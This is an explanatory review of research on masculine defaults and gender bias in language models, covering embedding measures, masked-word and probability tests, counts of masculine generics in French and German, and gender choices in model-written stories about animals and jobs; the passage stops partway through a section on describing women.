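Word counts help explain why a model writes "he", but they are weak evidence of whether it associates people in general with men. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) point out in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* that "he" may be common simply because writers use it for someone of unknown gender, so they compared the contexts in which words occur.

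Language models represent a word as a long list of numbers, known as a vector or embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. To measure how similar two vectors **u** and **v** are, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and the vectors of unrelated words score close to 0. In the vectors Bailey and colleagues used, *scientist* scored 0.767 with *researcher* and 0.036 with *instead*.

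A word's gender association is the difference between two averages of such scores:

association(*w*) = average cos(*w*, male words) − average cos(*w*, female words)

If a word's average similarity is 0.30 to words such as *he* and *man*, and 0.25 to words such as *she* and *woman*, its association is +0.05, so it leans male. This measure can be misleading in languages with grammatical gender. Spanish *luna* ("moon") regularly occurs with feminine articles and adjectives, so its vector can lean feminine whatever people associate with the moon. Xiao and Li try to separate the effect of grammatical gender from that of people's associations.

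Bailey and colleagues applied the method to vectors built from more than 630 billion words of web text, mostly English. They compared 30 words for people, such as *person* and *humanity*, with lists of words for men and for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, by 0.47 standard deviations. This moderate difference is much smaller than the 1.24 that earlier research found for the stereotype linking men with science and women with the arts.

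Words for women were also closer to traits that people consider typical of women, such as *compassionate*, than to traits they consider typical of men, while words for men were about equally close to both. We would expect this pattern if men can stand for people in general but women stand mainly for women.

Word frequency can distort such measurements. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, showed that two common methods of building vectors give frequent words a male association even when the text's words are shuffled. Shuffled text contains no real associations, so the male association must come from the method. *People* and *person* are frequent words, so a similar artefact could inflate the difference that Bailey and colleagues found, although they report that the difference held up under a range of checks.

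### Abstract words lean male

Newer research extends the question from words for people to the whole vocabulary. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, took about 100,000 English words and phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They measured each term's gender association in 12 language models, using a variant of the formula above. They computed a single direction from female to male using five pairs such as *man* and *woman*, then took the cosine between that direction and each term.

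In all 12 models, more abstract terms had a stronger male association. Average concreteness was 3.42 in the most feminine tenth of terms and 2.83 in the most masculine tenth. Among words for communication, for instance, *crying* and *whisper* were at the female and concrete end, while *justify* and *vindicate* were at the male and abstract end.

The mean correlation between masculinity and concreteness was a modest −0.174. Gender association therefore accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in concreteness (the square of the correlation). The correlation was −0.252 for phrases but only −0.085 for single words, which is less than 1% of the variation. A word's abstractness is therefore a very weak predictor of its gender association.

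The pattern is nevertheless widespread. For single words, it appeared in 33 of 35 areas of meaning, even when nouns for people were excluded, and it remained after Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan controlled for word frequency. They also found it in Persian and Estonian, which have no grammatical gender, so masculine generics cannot be its only source. Other researchers asked three chatbots and many people for the first words that came to mind, and both gave more male-associated answers to abstract cues. The average correlations were between −0.14 and −0.22 for the chatbots and −0.18 for the people.

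A link between men and abstract words doesn't show that models treat men as the general case, because an abstract word need not be a general one. *Animal* covers many things, yet people rate it as fairly concrete, while *string theory* is narrow and very abstract. A closer test in the same study used Google Images. Terms with a stronger male association in text returned pictures of a wider range of objects, as expected if "male" were the broader category. The correlation was only 0.09, so this is weak support. Bailey and colleagues' comparison, which used words for people, is more direct evidence.

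### Filling in a hidden word

Researchers can also test what a model associates with *person* by hiding the word and seeing what the model puts in its place. This works well with BERT and RoBERTa, two older models trained to fill gaps in sentences.

In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) sampled sentences from 700 general novels and 336 works of science fiction, most from the twentieth century. They hid one word at a time and sorted RoBERTa's five most likely replacements by gender. When the hidden word was *person* or *people*, more than half of the replacements were also neutral. The rest included about twice as many masculine words as feminine.

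| Hidden word | Replacement | General fiction | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *person*, *people* | masculine | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| *person*, *people* | feminine | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| *woman*, *women* | masculine | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| *man*, *men* | feminine | 8.2% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues had removed sentences in which *man* means humankind, so this generic use does not explain the difference between the last two rows. Some of the sentences suggest that stereotypes contributed. Pat Cadigan's novel *Synners* describes a woman "who had invented brain sockets", but RoBERTa's most likely replacement was *man*, and none of its five suggestions was feminine. The model may have associated invention with men. The two-to-one ratio therefore reflects both a masculine default and stereotypes about what men and women do, and perhaps also the prominence of men in the novels.

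An earlier paper, *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021), describes a task with less room for stereotypes about jobs. A model reads "A person prepared a meal" and must judge whether a second sentence follows from it. Models leaned towards accepting that a man had prepared the meal, but judged that a woman might or might not have done so. Neither conclusion follows logically, and a stereotype about cooking would, if anything, have favoured the woman.

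### When the sentence says "woman"

A masculine default should no longer apply when the text states someone's gender. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this in *Is She Even Relevant?* with a BERT model they trained from scratch on 508 Dutch books. Dutch job titles such as *loodgieter* ("plumber") can refer to anyone, although many were historically masculine. Some jobs also have a title with a feminine suffix.

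Klein and colleagues used pairs such as *vader* and *moeder* ("father" and "mother") to find the direction that best separates male from female words in the model's vectors. They then gave the model short sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber") and checked whether the job title's vector fell on the male or female side. BERT adjusts a word's vector to fit the sentence around it, so *loodgieter* should move to the female side in this example.

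When a male-dominated job had an unmarked title, the title's vector fell on the female side in only 9% of sentences about a woman. A feminine suffix raised this to 83%. Converting all the results into the share of job titles on the male side shows that it mattered little whom the sentence was about.

| Job title | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated job, unmarked title | 93% | 91% |
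| Female-dominated job, unmarked title | 40% | 40% |
| Male-dominated job, feminine suffix | – | 17% |
| Female-dominated job, feminine suffix | – | 3% |

By these figures, the model relied on the job title and ignored male cues as much as female ones, although Klein and colleagues emphasise the female ones. The unmarked titles still show a masculine default, because over 90% of those for male-dominated jobs fell on the male side, while only 60% of those for female-dominated jobs fell on the female side. Equally strong stereotypes would have produced similar figures, although one set of jobs may be more gender-skewed than the other.

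The model learned from only about 26 million words, a tiny amount by current standards, and the test covered only the vector for the job title. The model may still have stored the subject's gender elsewhere and been able to use it to choose a later pronoun. So the result does not show that today's large models would call the woman "he", or how well translation systems use such cues.

The same study found that information about male words was spread over many of the vectors' dimensions, while information about female words was concentrated in a few. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reported a similar asymmetry in a small English model. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) split an English model's predictions into contributions from the words of the sentence and from fixed numbers inside the model. The fixed numbers pushed the predictions towards "he", and predicting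 "she" required evidence from the words. This resembles Jakobson's account of *lion* and *lioness*, in which only the feminine form adds information.

In that model's training text, "he" was almost four times as frequent as "she", and frequency is probably the main source of the masculine default. But frequency does not fully explain which form a model treats as the default. Jumelet and colleagues found that the model also treated the singular as the default over the plural, even though the singular was rarer in the training text.

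## How often do models write masculine generics in languages with grammatical gender?

In French, language models use masculine generics in more than a quarter of their answers to everyday requests, and in nearly three quarters of the answers that mention people. French speakers use them about as often. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, counted the masculine generics in six models' answers to prompts asking, for example, how some medicines cause weight gain or what it takes to become a lifeguard.

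### Finding the masculine generics

To count masculine generics automatically, a program needs a list of nouns for people. Doyen and Todirascu started from an existing list of 1,107 French nouns and added entries from two dictionaries, the online database Wikidata and a collection of masculine and feminine noun pairs. Some of these sources also contain words for animals and objects. *Distributeur*, for example, can mean a distributor or a dispenser. The researchers therefore trained three classifiers to recognise nouns for people, and kept a noun from the less reliable sources only if all three classified it as one. The finished database has 16,652 nouns.

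To exclude references to actual men, Doyen and Todirascu removed prompts in which a noun for a person followed a word like *mon* ("my") or *ce* ("this"), as in *cet étudiant* ("this student"). They also removed prompts containing *qui* ("who"), and prompts or answers that contained names. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, check each remaining noun in context, because *facteur* can mean a postman or a factor. On a test set of 2,013 nouns, its judgments closely matched those of two human annotators.

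The prompts came from four French collections. One contained questions and answers written by French Wikipedia users, and another contained conversations written by people for the volunteer project Open Assistant. The other two were a translated Anthropic dataset and a set of requests generated by GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 requests made up about two thirds of the prompts in the main experiment. In that experiment, each model answered 10,000 prompts that contained no masculine generic. In a second experiment, each model answered 4,556 prompts that contained one.

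The six models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3. All are fairly small and date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Doyen and Todirascu counted an answer as biased if it contained at least one masculine generic.

### More than a quarter, or nearly three quarters

The table averages the results of the six models and compares them with the answers that people wrote.

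| Answers | Contain a masculine generic | Contain one, among answers that mention people | Masculine generics as a share of all nouns for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, prompt without a masculine generic | 27.6% | 73% | 56% |
| Models, prompt with a masculine generic | 78.6% | 95% | 79% |
| People, Wikipedia | 30.9% | 73% | 61% |
| People, Open Assistant | 22.9% | 74% | 65% |

The 27.6% figure is low mainly because most answers did not mention people. One of the prompts asks whether goldfish can survive in mint syrup, and a model can answer that without using a noun for a person. Dividing 27.6% by 73% gives the share of answers that mentioned people, about 38%. The six models hardly differed, with overall rates between 26.6% and 30.0%.

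A 2025 preprint of the study gave an overall rate of 39.5%. The difference could arise solely because more answers mentioned people. If 73% of the answers that mention people contain a masculine generic, the overall rate rises to 39.5% when 54% of answers mention people instead of 38%. A different mix of prompts, or a less strict check on words like *facteur*, could produce that change. The 73% is therefore more informative than the overall rate.

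The human answers had almost the same rate among answers that mention people, and a slightly higher share of masculine generics among all nouns for people than any model's answers. The French figures therefore show no sign that the models' way of choosing words strengthened the default. But the comparison is rough, because the people answered only the questions in their own collections, while the models mostly answered requests that GPT-3.5 had generated.

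Better human baselines are hard to find. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025), in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, examined masculine generics in the German press and noted that there are still few studies of how people actually use them. One reason is that someone has to read each noun in context to tell whether it is generic.

### Do models copy the user's wording?

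When the prompt contained a masculine generic, the share of answers containing one rose by 51 percentage points. Most of the increase occurred because prompts about people, such as lifeguards, led to more answers about people, rather than because the models copied the user. The share of answers that mentioned people rose from about 38% to 83%. That would have raised the share containing a masculine generic to about 61% even if the models had written about people exactly as before.

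Copying may explain some of the other 18 points. Masculine generics rose from 56% to 79% of all nouns for people, while neutral nouns such as *personne* ("person") fell from 16% to 7%. A model that repeats *sauveteur* ("lifeguard") from the question would produce this pattern. However, the two sets of prompts contained different questions, and questions about jobs may lead models to use masculine nouns more often than questions about health or science.

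The filtering was also uneven, removing between 28% and 66% of each model's answers from the first experiment but only about 2% or less from the second. If the second set still contained more references to actual men, its measured rate of masculine generics would be too high.

A cleaner test is to ask the same question in different gender forms. Schmidt and Hess, in *Tackling the Generic Masculine*, wrote German prompts about 50 situations, each in a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version. They gave all 150 prompts to Mistral 7B, a small model, and used a larger model to classify the answers. Mistral 7B's answers matched the form of the prompt in only 47% of cases.

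### Gender-fair language without being asked

Models rarely used forms that name both genders unless the user asked for them. In answers to French prompts without a masculine generic, inclusive forms such as *il ou elle* ("he or she") appeared in 0.1% to 0.9% of answers, depending on the model. Neutral nouns, mostly *personne*, appeared in 9% to 13%. The human answers were similar, with inclusive forms in about 0.3% and neutral nouns in 9% to 10%.

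Llama 3 8B used the most inclusive forms. It often added a feminine ending in brackets, as in *vendeur(euse)* ("seller"), but sometimes formed the ending incorrectly or attached it to a noun that does not refer to a person. None of the models used new pronouns such as *iel*, which some French speakers use as a singular "they", except when explaining what the pronouns mean.

Doyen and Todirascu also ranked the models on three measures together: few masculine generics, many inclusive forms and many neutral nouns. They called a model Pareto optimal if no other did at least as well on all three and better on at least one. Llama 3 8B met this standard most reliably in both experiments. But its advantage came largely from inclusive forms, which made up less than 1% of its nouns for people, so the ranking is a poor guide to how its answers would strike a reader.

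In Schmidt and Hess's German test, the model used neutral or inclusive wording in 12% of its answers when it had no special instructions. Two thirds of the prompts were masculine or feminine, so a model that always followed the user's wording would have given neutral or inclusive answers 33% of the time. The 12% amounts to 18 answers, so the model gave gendered answers to at least 32 of the 50 neutral prompts. Some of those answers may have been feminine, so they may not all be masculine generics.

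### Veterinarians on the steps

Besides counting the forms a model writes, researchers can test which gender it associates with a form by giving it a sentence about a group and measuring what it predicts next. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) did this in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, using sentence pairs from a French experiment on human readers. The noun for the group in the first sentence is called the antecedent, and a later word that refers to the same people is a coreferent.

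One English item begins "The athletes were waiting on the steps." The second sentence starts "It was obvious that some of the", and the researchers compute how likely the model is to continue with *men*, *women* or *people*. They repeat the measurement with *sportsmen* and *sportswomen* in place of *athletes*. A model without a masculine default should assign *men* and *women* about equal probability after *athletes*.

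Bartl and colleagues tested six English models and focused on the largest, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. It usually matched the gender of the antecedent, so *women* was the most likely word after *sportswomen*. But after neutral nouns like *athletes*, *men* was about three times as likely as *women*. Even after feminine nouns, *people* was 21% less likely than *men*, even though, of the two, only *people* would have been correct.

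The singular version used *he*, *she* and *they*. After a neutral noun such as *the athlete*, *he* was the most likely pronoun, and *they* was about 12% as likely as *he*. This result combines a bias toward men with a bias against singular *they*, so the plural comparison between *men* and *women* is easier to interpret.

For German, the researchers used ten nouns in eight forms each and tested one model, Leo Mistral 7B. The item about the steps becomes:

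- First sentence: *Die Tierärztinnen und Tierärzte warteten auf den Stufen* ("The female and male veterinarians were waiting on the steps").
- Second sentence, up to the gap: *Es war offensichtlich, dass einige ...* ("It was obvious that some ...").
- Possible next words: *Männer* ("men"), *Frauen* ("women") or a neutral word for people.

*Männer* was the most likely of the three words after every form, including the word pair in either order, the internal I (*TierärztInnen*) and the forms with an asterisk, a colon or an underscore. The gender-fair forms made *Frauen* and the neutral word more likely than the plain masculine did, and the asterisk raised the probability of *Frauen* the most.

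*Männer* also ranked first after the purely feminine *Tierärztinnen*, so the result looks more like a general preference for the word *Männer* than a reading of the antecedent. The choice of word for the gap explained 33% of the variation in the German probabilities, while its match with the antecedent explained only 5%. In the English plural test, the figures were 3% and 19%.

The wording of the German item may have contributed. "Some of the men" has to refer to people already mentioned, but *einige Männer* means "some men", who could be bystanders. A sentence about female veterinarians on the steps and some cheerful men nearby is good German.

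In a pilot, Bartl and colleagues also let the German model continue the sentences freely, and one of them classified the 160 continuations. The masculine bias was much weaker in these. Gender-inclusive nouns mostly led to neutral wording, and word pairs led to more word pairs. The model often repeated the noun from the first sentence, which is some evidence that models copy the forms they see. A strong preference between three fixed words may therefore not show up in what a model writes.

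The results for pronouns are different again. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on German sentences such as *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ... an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("The veterinarian said that ... does not work at weekends"). The noun is feminine, so the missing pronoun should be *sie* ("she"). The models almost always chose the right pronoun, and were as accurate with *sie* as with *er* ("he"). Accuracy for both pronouns fell sharply when sentences about another person came in between.

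So German models can match a pronoun to a feminine noun when grammar requires it. They did far worse with gender-inclusive nouns such as *Tierarzt\*in*. Mewes and colleagues counted either of two new pronouns, *xier* and *en*, as correct after these nouns, but the models almost never preferred one unless an earlier sentence had used it. Both pronouns are rare in German, so this part of the test measures familiarity with new words as well as any default.

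### Separating the default from stereotypes

A general preference for masculine forms can hide a stereotype or be mistaken for one. In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) estimated this preference separately for each model and language so that they could use it as a baseline for measuring stereotypes. Their test covers 30 European languages, including Spanish, German and eight Slavic languages.

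It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. In Slovak, for instance, a man says *Som emotívny* ("I am emotional") and a woman says *Som emotívna*. Each pair belongs to one of 16 stereotypes, such as "women are neat" or "men are leaders". If a sentence doesn't show gender in a particular language, the researchers add a phrase such as "he said" or "she said".

For each version, they compute the average log-probability of its tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes one at a time. Call these averages ℓ(masc) and ℓ(fem). The masculine score of the pair is then

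*r* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(masc) − ℓ(fem)))

A score of 0.5 means that the model assigns the two versions equal probability, and a higher score means that the masculine version is more probable. A stereotype's masculine rate is the average score of all its sentences. Rowe and colleagues estimate the default by averaging the rates of seven stereotypes about women and seven about men, assuming that the two sets roughly cancel out.

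Suppose a model's default in some language is 0.60, and a typical sentence about being neat has an average log-probability of −2.2 in the masculine and −2.0 in the feminine. Its score is 1 / (1 + e^0.2), or 0.45. This is close to even but 0.15 below the default, so the model associates neatness with women even though it favours the masculine in general.

Being neat could also score 0.55 in a language with a default of 0.70. The model would then prefer the masculine form of the sentence but still have the same stereotype. A researcher who checked only which form the model preferred would miss the stereotype.

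Across 24 models, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders and are strong, tough and professional. Larger models had stronger stereotypes, and instruction tuning did not consistently weaken them. These results concern departures from the default, so they don't show whether the default is stronger in larger models.

The estimate of the default is approximate. If the stereotypes about men are stronger than those about women, some of the stereotypes' effect is counted as part of the default. Rowe and colleagues also note that models may favour masculine forms partly because those forms often take fewer tokens. A person who says "I am emotional" is one particular speaker, so the Slovak masculine here is not a masculine generic. EuroGEST measures a wider preference for masculine forms, of which masculine generics are one part.

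### What a count of masculine forms leaves out

None of these tests shows that a reader was misled. Doyen and Todirascu's count treats all masculine nouns alike, although some are much more likely than others to make a reader think of men. The most frequent of these nouns in answers to prompts without a masculine generic included *professionnel* ("professional", 1,251 times) and *utilisateur* ("user", 1,057 times). A model could have added the feminine forms, *professionnelle* and *utilisatrice*.

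The list also includes *parent*, which appears 347 times. French readers normally take *les parents* to mean mothers and fathers, and the word has no feminine form with that meaning. *Homme* ("man") appears 409 times. It may mean humankind in some of these cases, but others could be references to men that the filters missed.

Readers interpret even ordinary masculine generics differently, depending on the noun and on their own gender. In the German study *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?*, people filled gaps in sentences with first names. One sentence was about a hairdresser who opens the salon on a Monday, usually a day off. Participants were more likely to consider women when the noun was plural or described a role associated with women, such as kindergarten teacher. Singular nouns for roles associated with men, such as programmer, mostly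 made them think of men. Men were also more likely than women to read the masculine as referring only to men.

Two models with the same score could therefore affect readers differently if one mostly writes about "users" in the plural and the other about "the programmer" in the singular. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to show people the models' answers and ask who they imagine, as psychologists have done with sentences written for experiments.

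## What do models do in English, where most nouns have no gender?

An English writer can mention "the doctor" or "the bear" without specifying a gender, but most stories soon need a pronoun or a name. The gender that language models then choose depends on the character. In recent tests, models almost never made talking animals female, but they often made doctors and chefs women.

### Talking animals

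In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to finish a very short story about an animal. They chose animals partly because earlier research had found more gender bias in children's stories about animals than in stories about people. They also expected developers to have adjusted their models for stories about doctors or flight attendants, but not bears.

The models had to continue the line "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving" in up to three sentences. The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature setting. They collected 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in all.

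A program then worked out which pronouns referred to the animal. *He* counted as masculine, *she* as feminine, and *it* or *they* as neutral. Some stories used no pronoun and just repeated "the bear", and the table combines these with the neutral ones. The last column, calculated from the other figures, excludes both groups.

| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered characters |
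|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a feminine animal, and the true number may be lower. When Finkley and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that a fifth of the stories the program had labelled feminine were mislabelled.

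More than half of the feminine characters were cats, but even among cats with a gender, masculine ones were more common. Bears were feminine in 8 of 3,400 stories. Feminine characters were rarer in the kitchen stories (1.8%) than in the river stories (2.8%), even though a kitchen might have suggested a female character. Changing the sampling temperature made little difference, which suggests that the bias did not come mainly from how the software picks words.

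### 41% or 95%?

When the models gave an animal a gender, it was masculine 95% of the time, compared with 75% for people. If animals without a gender are also counted, the models made 41% of all animals masculine and people made 40%, so the models look no more biased than people by that measure.

The first figure measures how often characters are male, and the second measures which gender a model tends to use when it gives a character one. The choice of measure matters most for Mistral Medium, which wrote fewer than half as many masculine characters as GPT-5.1 and so looks much less biased by the first. But it wrote only nine feminine characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats, and had the strongest bias of any model by the second.

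The human figures come from an earlier survey by *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same story. The introduction hid the survey's purpose. But participants had found the survey through social media or email and could win merchandise, so they were not a representative sample. Of those who gave their gender, 56% were women. The general public might have written more or fewer feminine characters.

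The survey also used only the river, so the models' river stories give a fairer comparison. In those stories, 65.6% of the animals were neutral or had no pronoun, 31.6% were masculine and 2.8% were feminine. The models wrote fewer masculine characters than people did, but only about a fifth as many feminine ones. The masculine share of gendered characters falls slightly, to 92%, still well above the 75% for people.

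Finkley and colleagues argue that a preference for neutral wording may have made the bias worse. The figures support this only in part. If neutral wording had replaced masculine and feminine characters at the same rate, the models' river stories would have kept the human ratio of three to one, with about 26% masculine and 9% feminine characters. The models must have removed feminine characters more often or had a stronger masculine preference to begin with. The most neutral models also did not consistently write the fewest feminine characters. OLMo3, the most neutral, wrote more of them than GPT-5.1, the least neutral.

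The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender as a precaution. Walsh calls this a hypothesis in a University of Washington news release (2026), because outsiders cannot see how most of these models were trained. The large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, two models from the same company, is consistent with the hypothesis, but differences in the training text could also explain it.

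A simpler explanation for some of the neutral wording is that English speakers ordinarily call an animal "it". The models referred to birds neutrally in 96% of their stories, and people did so in 64% of theirs. The models used "they" for a single animal only twice, although one might expect a model trained to use inclusive language to choose that word. About 3% of the people used "they" this way.

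### Doctors, chefs and truck drivers

In stories about people at work, however, models often write about more women than men. For *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (2024), Spillner had GPT-3.5 write about a day in the life of someone in each of 66 jobs. Of the main characters, 1,171 were women and 609 were men. People associate half of the jobs with men and half with women, so a model that simply followed stereotypes should have produced about as many men as women.

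In nearly all the jobs that people associate with women, every main character was a woman. Among the jobs associated with men, carpenters and butchers were still mostly men, while pilots and professors were close to an even split. In seven others, including doctor, lawyer, dentist and astronaut, at least 80% of the main characters were women.

*From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger version of this pattern in six mostly small models, including GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the models for the opening of a story and the main character's full name, then inferred the character's gender from the name. At least 80% of the characters were women in 58 of 100 jobs, and at least 80% were men in only five.

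These stories still reflected stereotypes. When Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs from most male to most female, the order matched people's stereotypes well, and better than it matched American employment figures. The models seem to have kept the stereotypes while shifting most jobs towards women. Their default was feminine when measured against the stereotypes, as EuroGEST does for other languages.

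A much larger study, *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), found that models tend to give everyone in a job the same gender. It used GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium to generate more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 jobs. In a typical job, all of the DeepSeek and Mistral profiles had the same gender, as did 99% of the GPT-4 profiles and 89% of the Gemini profiles.

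The gender a model gave most often to workers in a job was usually also the majority among real workers. The opposite was true in 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, and in 20 of those the model made most of the workers women. For example, women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. The models still made truck drivers, electricians and construction workers overwhelmingly male.

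This study shows less clearly whether women were overrepresented overall. Averaged over the jobs, their share was somewhat higher than in the employment figures. Van der Linden and colleagues also fitted a curve to the data and read off its value for a job with a typical share of women. For such a job, women's share was 7 to 11 percentage points too high in three of the models, but 6 points too low for the four models combined. The reversals in particular jobs are therefore better evidence than any single overall figure.

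Overall figures also depend heavily on which jobs a study includes. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports on 360 stories about nine jobs, written by GPT-3.5, the model Spillner tested. Men were the main characters in 52% of them, compared with 34% in Spillner's study. One of the jobs was construction worker, for which 90% to 100% of the main characters were male in every region the stories covered.

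### Why would jobs and animals differ?

Animal and human characters can give opposite results, even for models with the same name. Gemini 2.5 made 1.7% of its animals feminine, but van der Linden and colleagues report that 85% of its software developers and 78% of its engineers were women. The studies may have used different versions of the model, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

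One explanation is that developers corrected the well-known bias about jobs but not the rest. Later training can have this effect. Thaler and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the share of women in OLMo's texts about occupations. Developers may not have intended this, since the people who write or rate example answers may prefer stories with female doctors.

If this explanation is right, male characters should also outnumber female ones in stories about people with no stated job. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) supports this. When the prompt gave a character no attributes, the models strongly favoured male characters on average. Adding attributes unrelated to gender stereotypes weakened the bias. Combinations of stereotypically feminine attributes weakened it further, while stereotypically masculine ones strengthened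 it.

The prompts also differ. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, and van der Linden and colleagues asked for a profile with a field for gender, so the models could rarely avoid choosing a gender. In the animal stories, they could write "it". A good test would give the same model the same prompt about a bear, a doctor and a person with no stated job, and ask for a name in each case.

### Who likes football?

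Models also lean towards women in areas other than jobs. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of young schoolchildren, including spelling mistakes. One child in a pair might take ballet lessons with a cousin called Sarah, while the other practises football with a cousin called Michael. The researchers asked three GPT models to imagine the writer of each sentence and give a name, age and gender. They repeated each request ten times.

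The models nearly always attributed the stereotypically feminine sentences to girls. They often attributed the masculine ones to girls as well. Fulgu and Capraro scored each answer as 1 for a girl, 0 for a boy and 0.5 for a non-binary child, and these are the averages:

| Sentences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically feminine | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Stereotypically masculine | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
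| Average of the two | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

A model that followed both stereotypes equally would average 0.5, so all three leaned towards girls. GPT-3.5 attributed a sentence to a girl in nine out of ten answers even though the child had described drawing themselves as a boy. When the researchers asked the model about these answers, it mentioned "diversity" in five cases. These explanations are weak evidence of why the model gave its answers, because it generates them afterwards in the same way as any other text.

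The two newer models leaned less towards girls, mainly because they attributed more of the masculine sentences to boys. GPT-4o still attributed a child's love of the colour blue to a girl in most of its answers. These results contradict the idea that the models always assume an unspecified person is male. But Fulgu and Capraro asked the models outright for a gender, so the results may not carry over to ordinary stories.

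### The words that set women apart

A model can write about many women and still describe them differently from men. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) developed a way to find such differences by applying the idea of markedness to descriptions of people.

The researchers asked a model for descriptions of people from named groups, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words that were unusually common in descriptions of a marked group, such as women, compared with descriptions of the unmarked group, here men. They used a weighted log-odds ratio, a statistical method from 2008, because a simple ratio would give too much weight to rare words. A word that appears twice in one set and once in the other may do so by chance.

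Suppose a word appears *a* times among the *A* words about women and *b* times among the *B* words about men. It also appears *p* times among the *P* words of a background collection, for which Cheng and colleagues used their other descriptions. The difference in log-odds is

δ = log[(*a* + *p*) / (*A* + *P* − *a* − *p*)] − log[(*b* + *p*) / (*B* + *P* − *b* − *p*)]

Adding the background counts pulls the two sides together, especially when the word is rare in the descriptions. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error then gives a score:

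*z* = δ / √(1/(*a* + *p*) + 1/(*b* + *p*))

The method keeps words with a *z* above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With invented numbers, let each of the three collections contain 1,000 words:

| Word | About women | About men | Background | δ | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *delicate* | 20 | 4 | 6 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| *poised* | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.3 |

Both words are five times as common in descriptions of women, but only *delicate* passes the threshold, because *poised* appears too few times to rule out chance. For a group such as Black women, a word must pass in comparison with both men and white people.

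Cheng and colleagues applied the method to 2,700 descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The words that distinguished descriptions of women included *delicate*, *petite*, *beauty* and *grace*. For non-binary people they included *gender*, *identity* and *norms*, so the descriptions were largely about being non-binary. *Resilience* appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. Most of these words are positive, so a test for insults would miss them.

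These results describe models from 2022 and 2023, and they are weaker evidence of a masculine default than the method's name suggests. The researchers decided in advance that men were the unmarked group, but they found many words that set men apart, including *beard*, *jawline* and *muscular*. If the models had treated men simply as people in general, there should have been fewer such words. The prompts also stated the person's gender, so the results don't show which gender a model would give a person when the prompt doesn't specify one.

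### More women, described differently

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to prompts that don't specify gender. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 for biographies and descriptions of people in 63 jobs, and used pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." to determine each person's gender. They also changed the background collection and adjusted the method so that it would no longer pick out very common words such as *a*, which the original study had counted as a word that set men apart.

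Women outnumbered men on average in all three models. Their share was higher in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 than in GPT-3.5, but it changed little among plumbers, carpenters and technicians.

To compare the descriptions, Mickel and colleagues also generated people whose gender the prompt did specify. They then measured whether the words for women who appeared without a request resembled the words for women the researchers had asked for. For each word in a set *S*, they found the most similar word in another set *T*, using one minus the cosine of their vectors as the distance, and averaged these distances to get *d*(*S*, *T*). The score for *S* is

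score(*S*) = *d*(*S*, words for requested women) − *d*(*S*, words for requested men)

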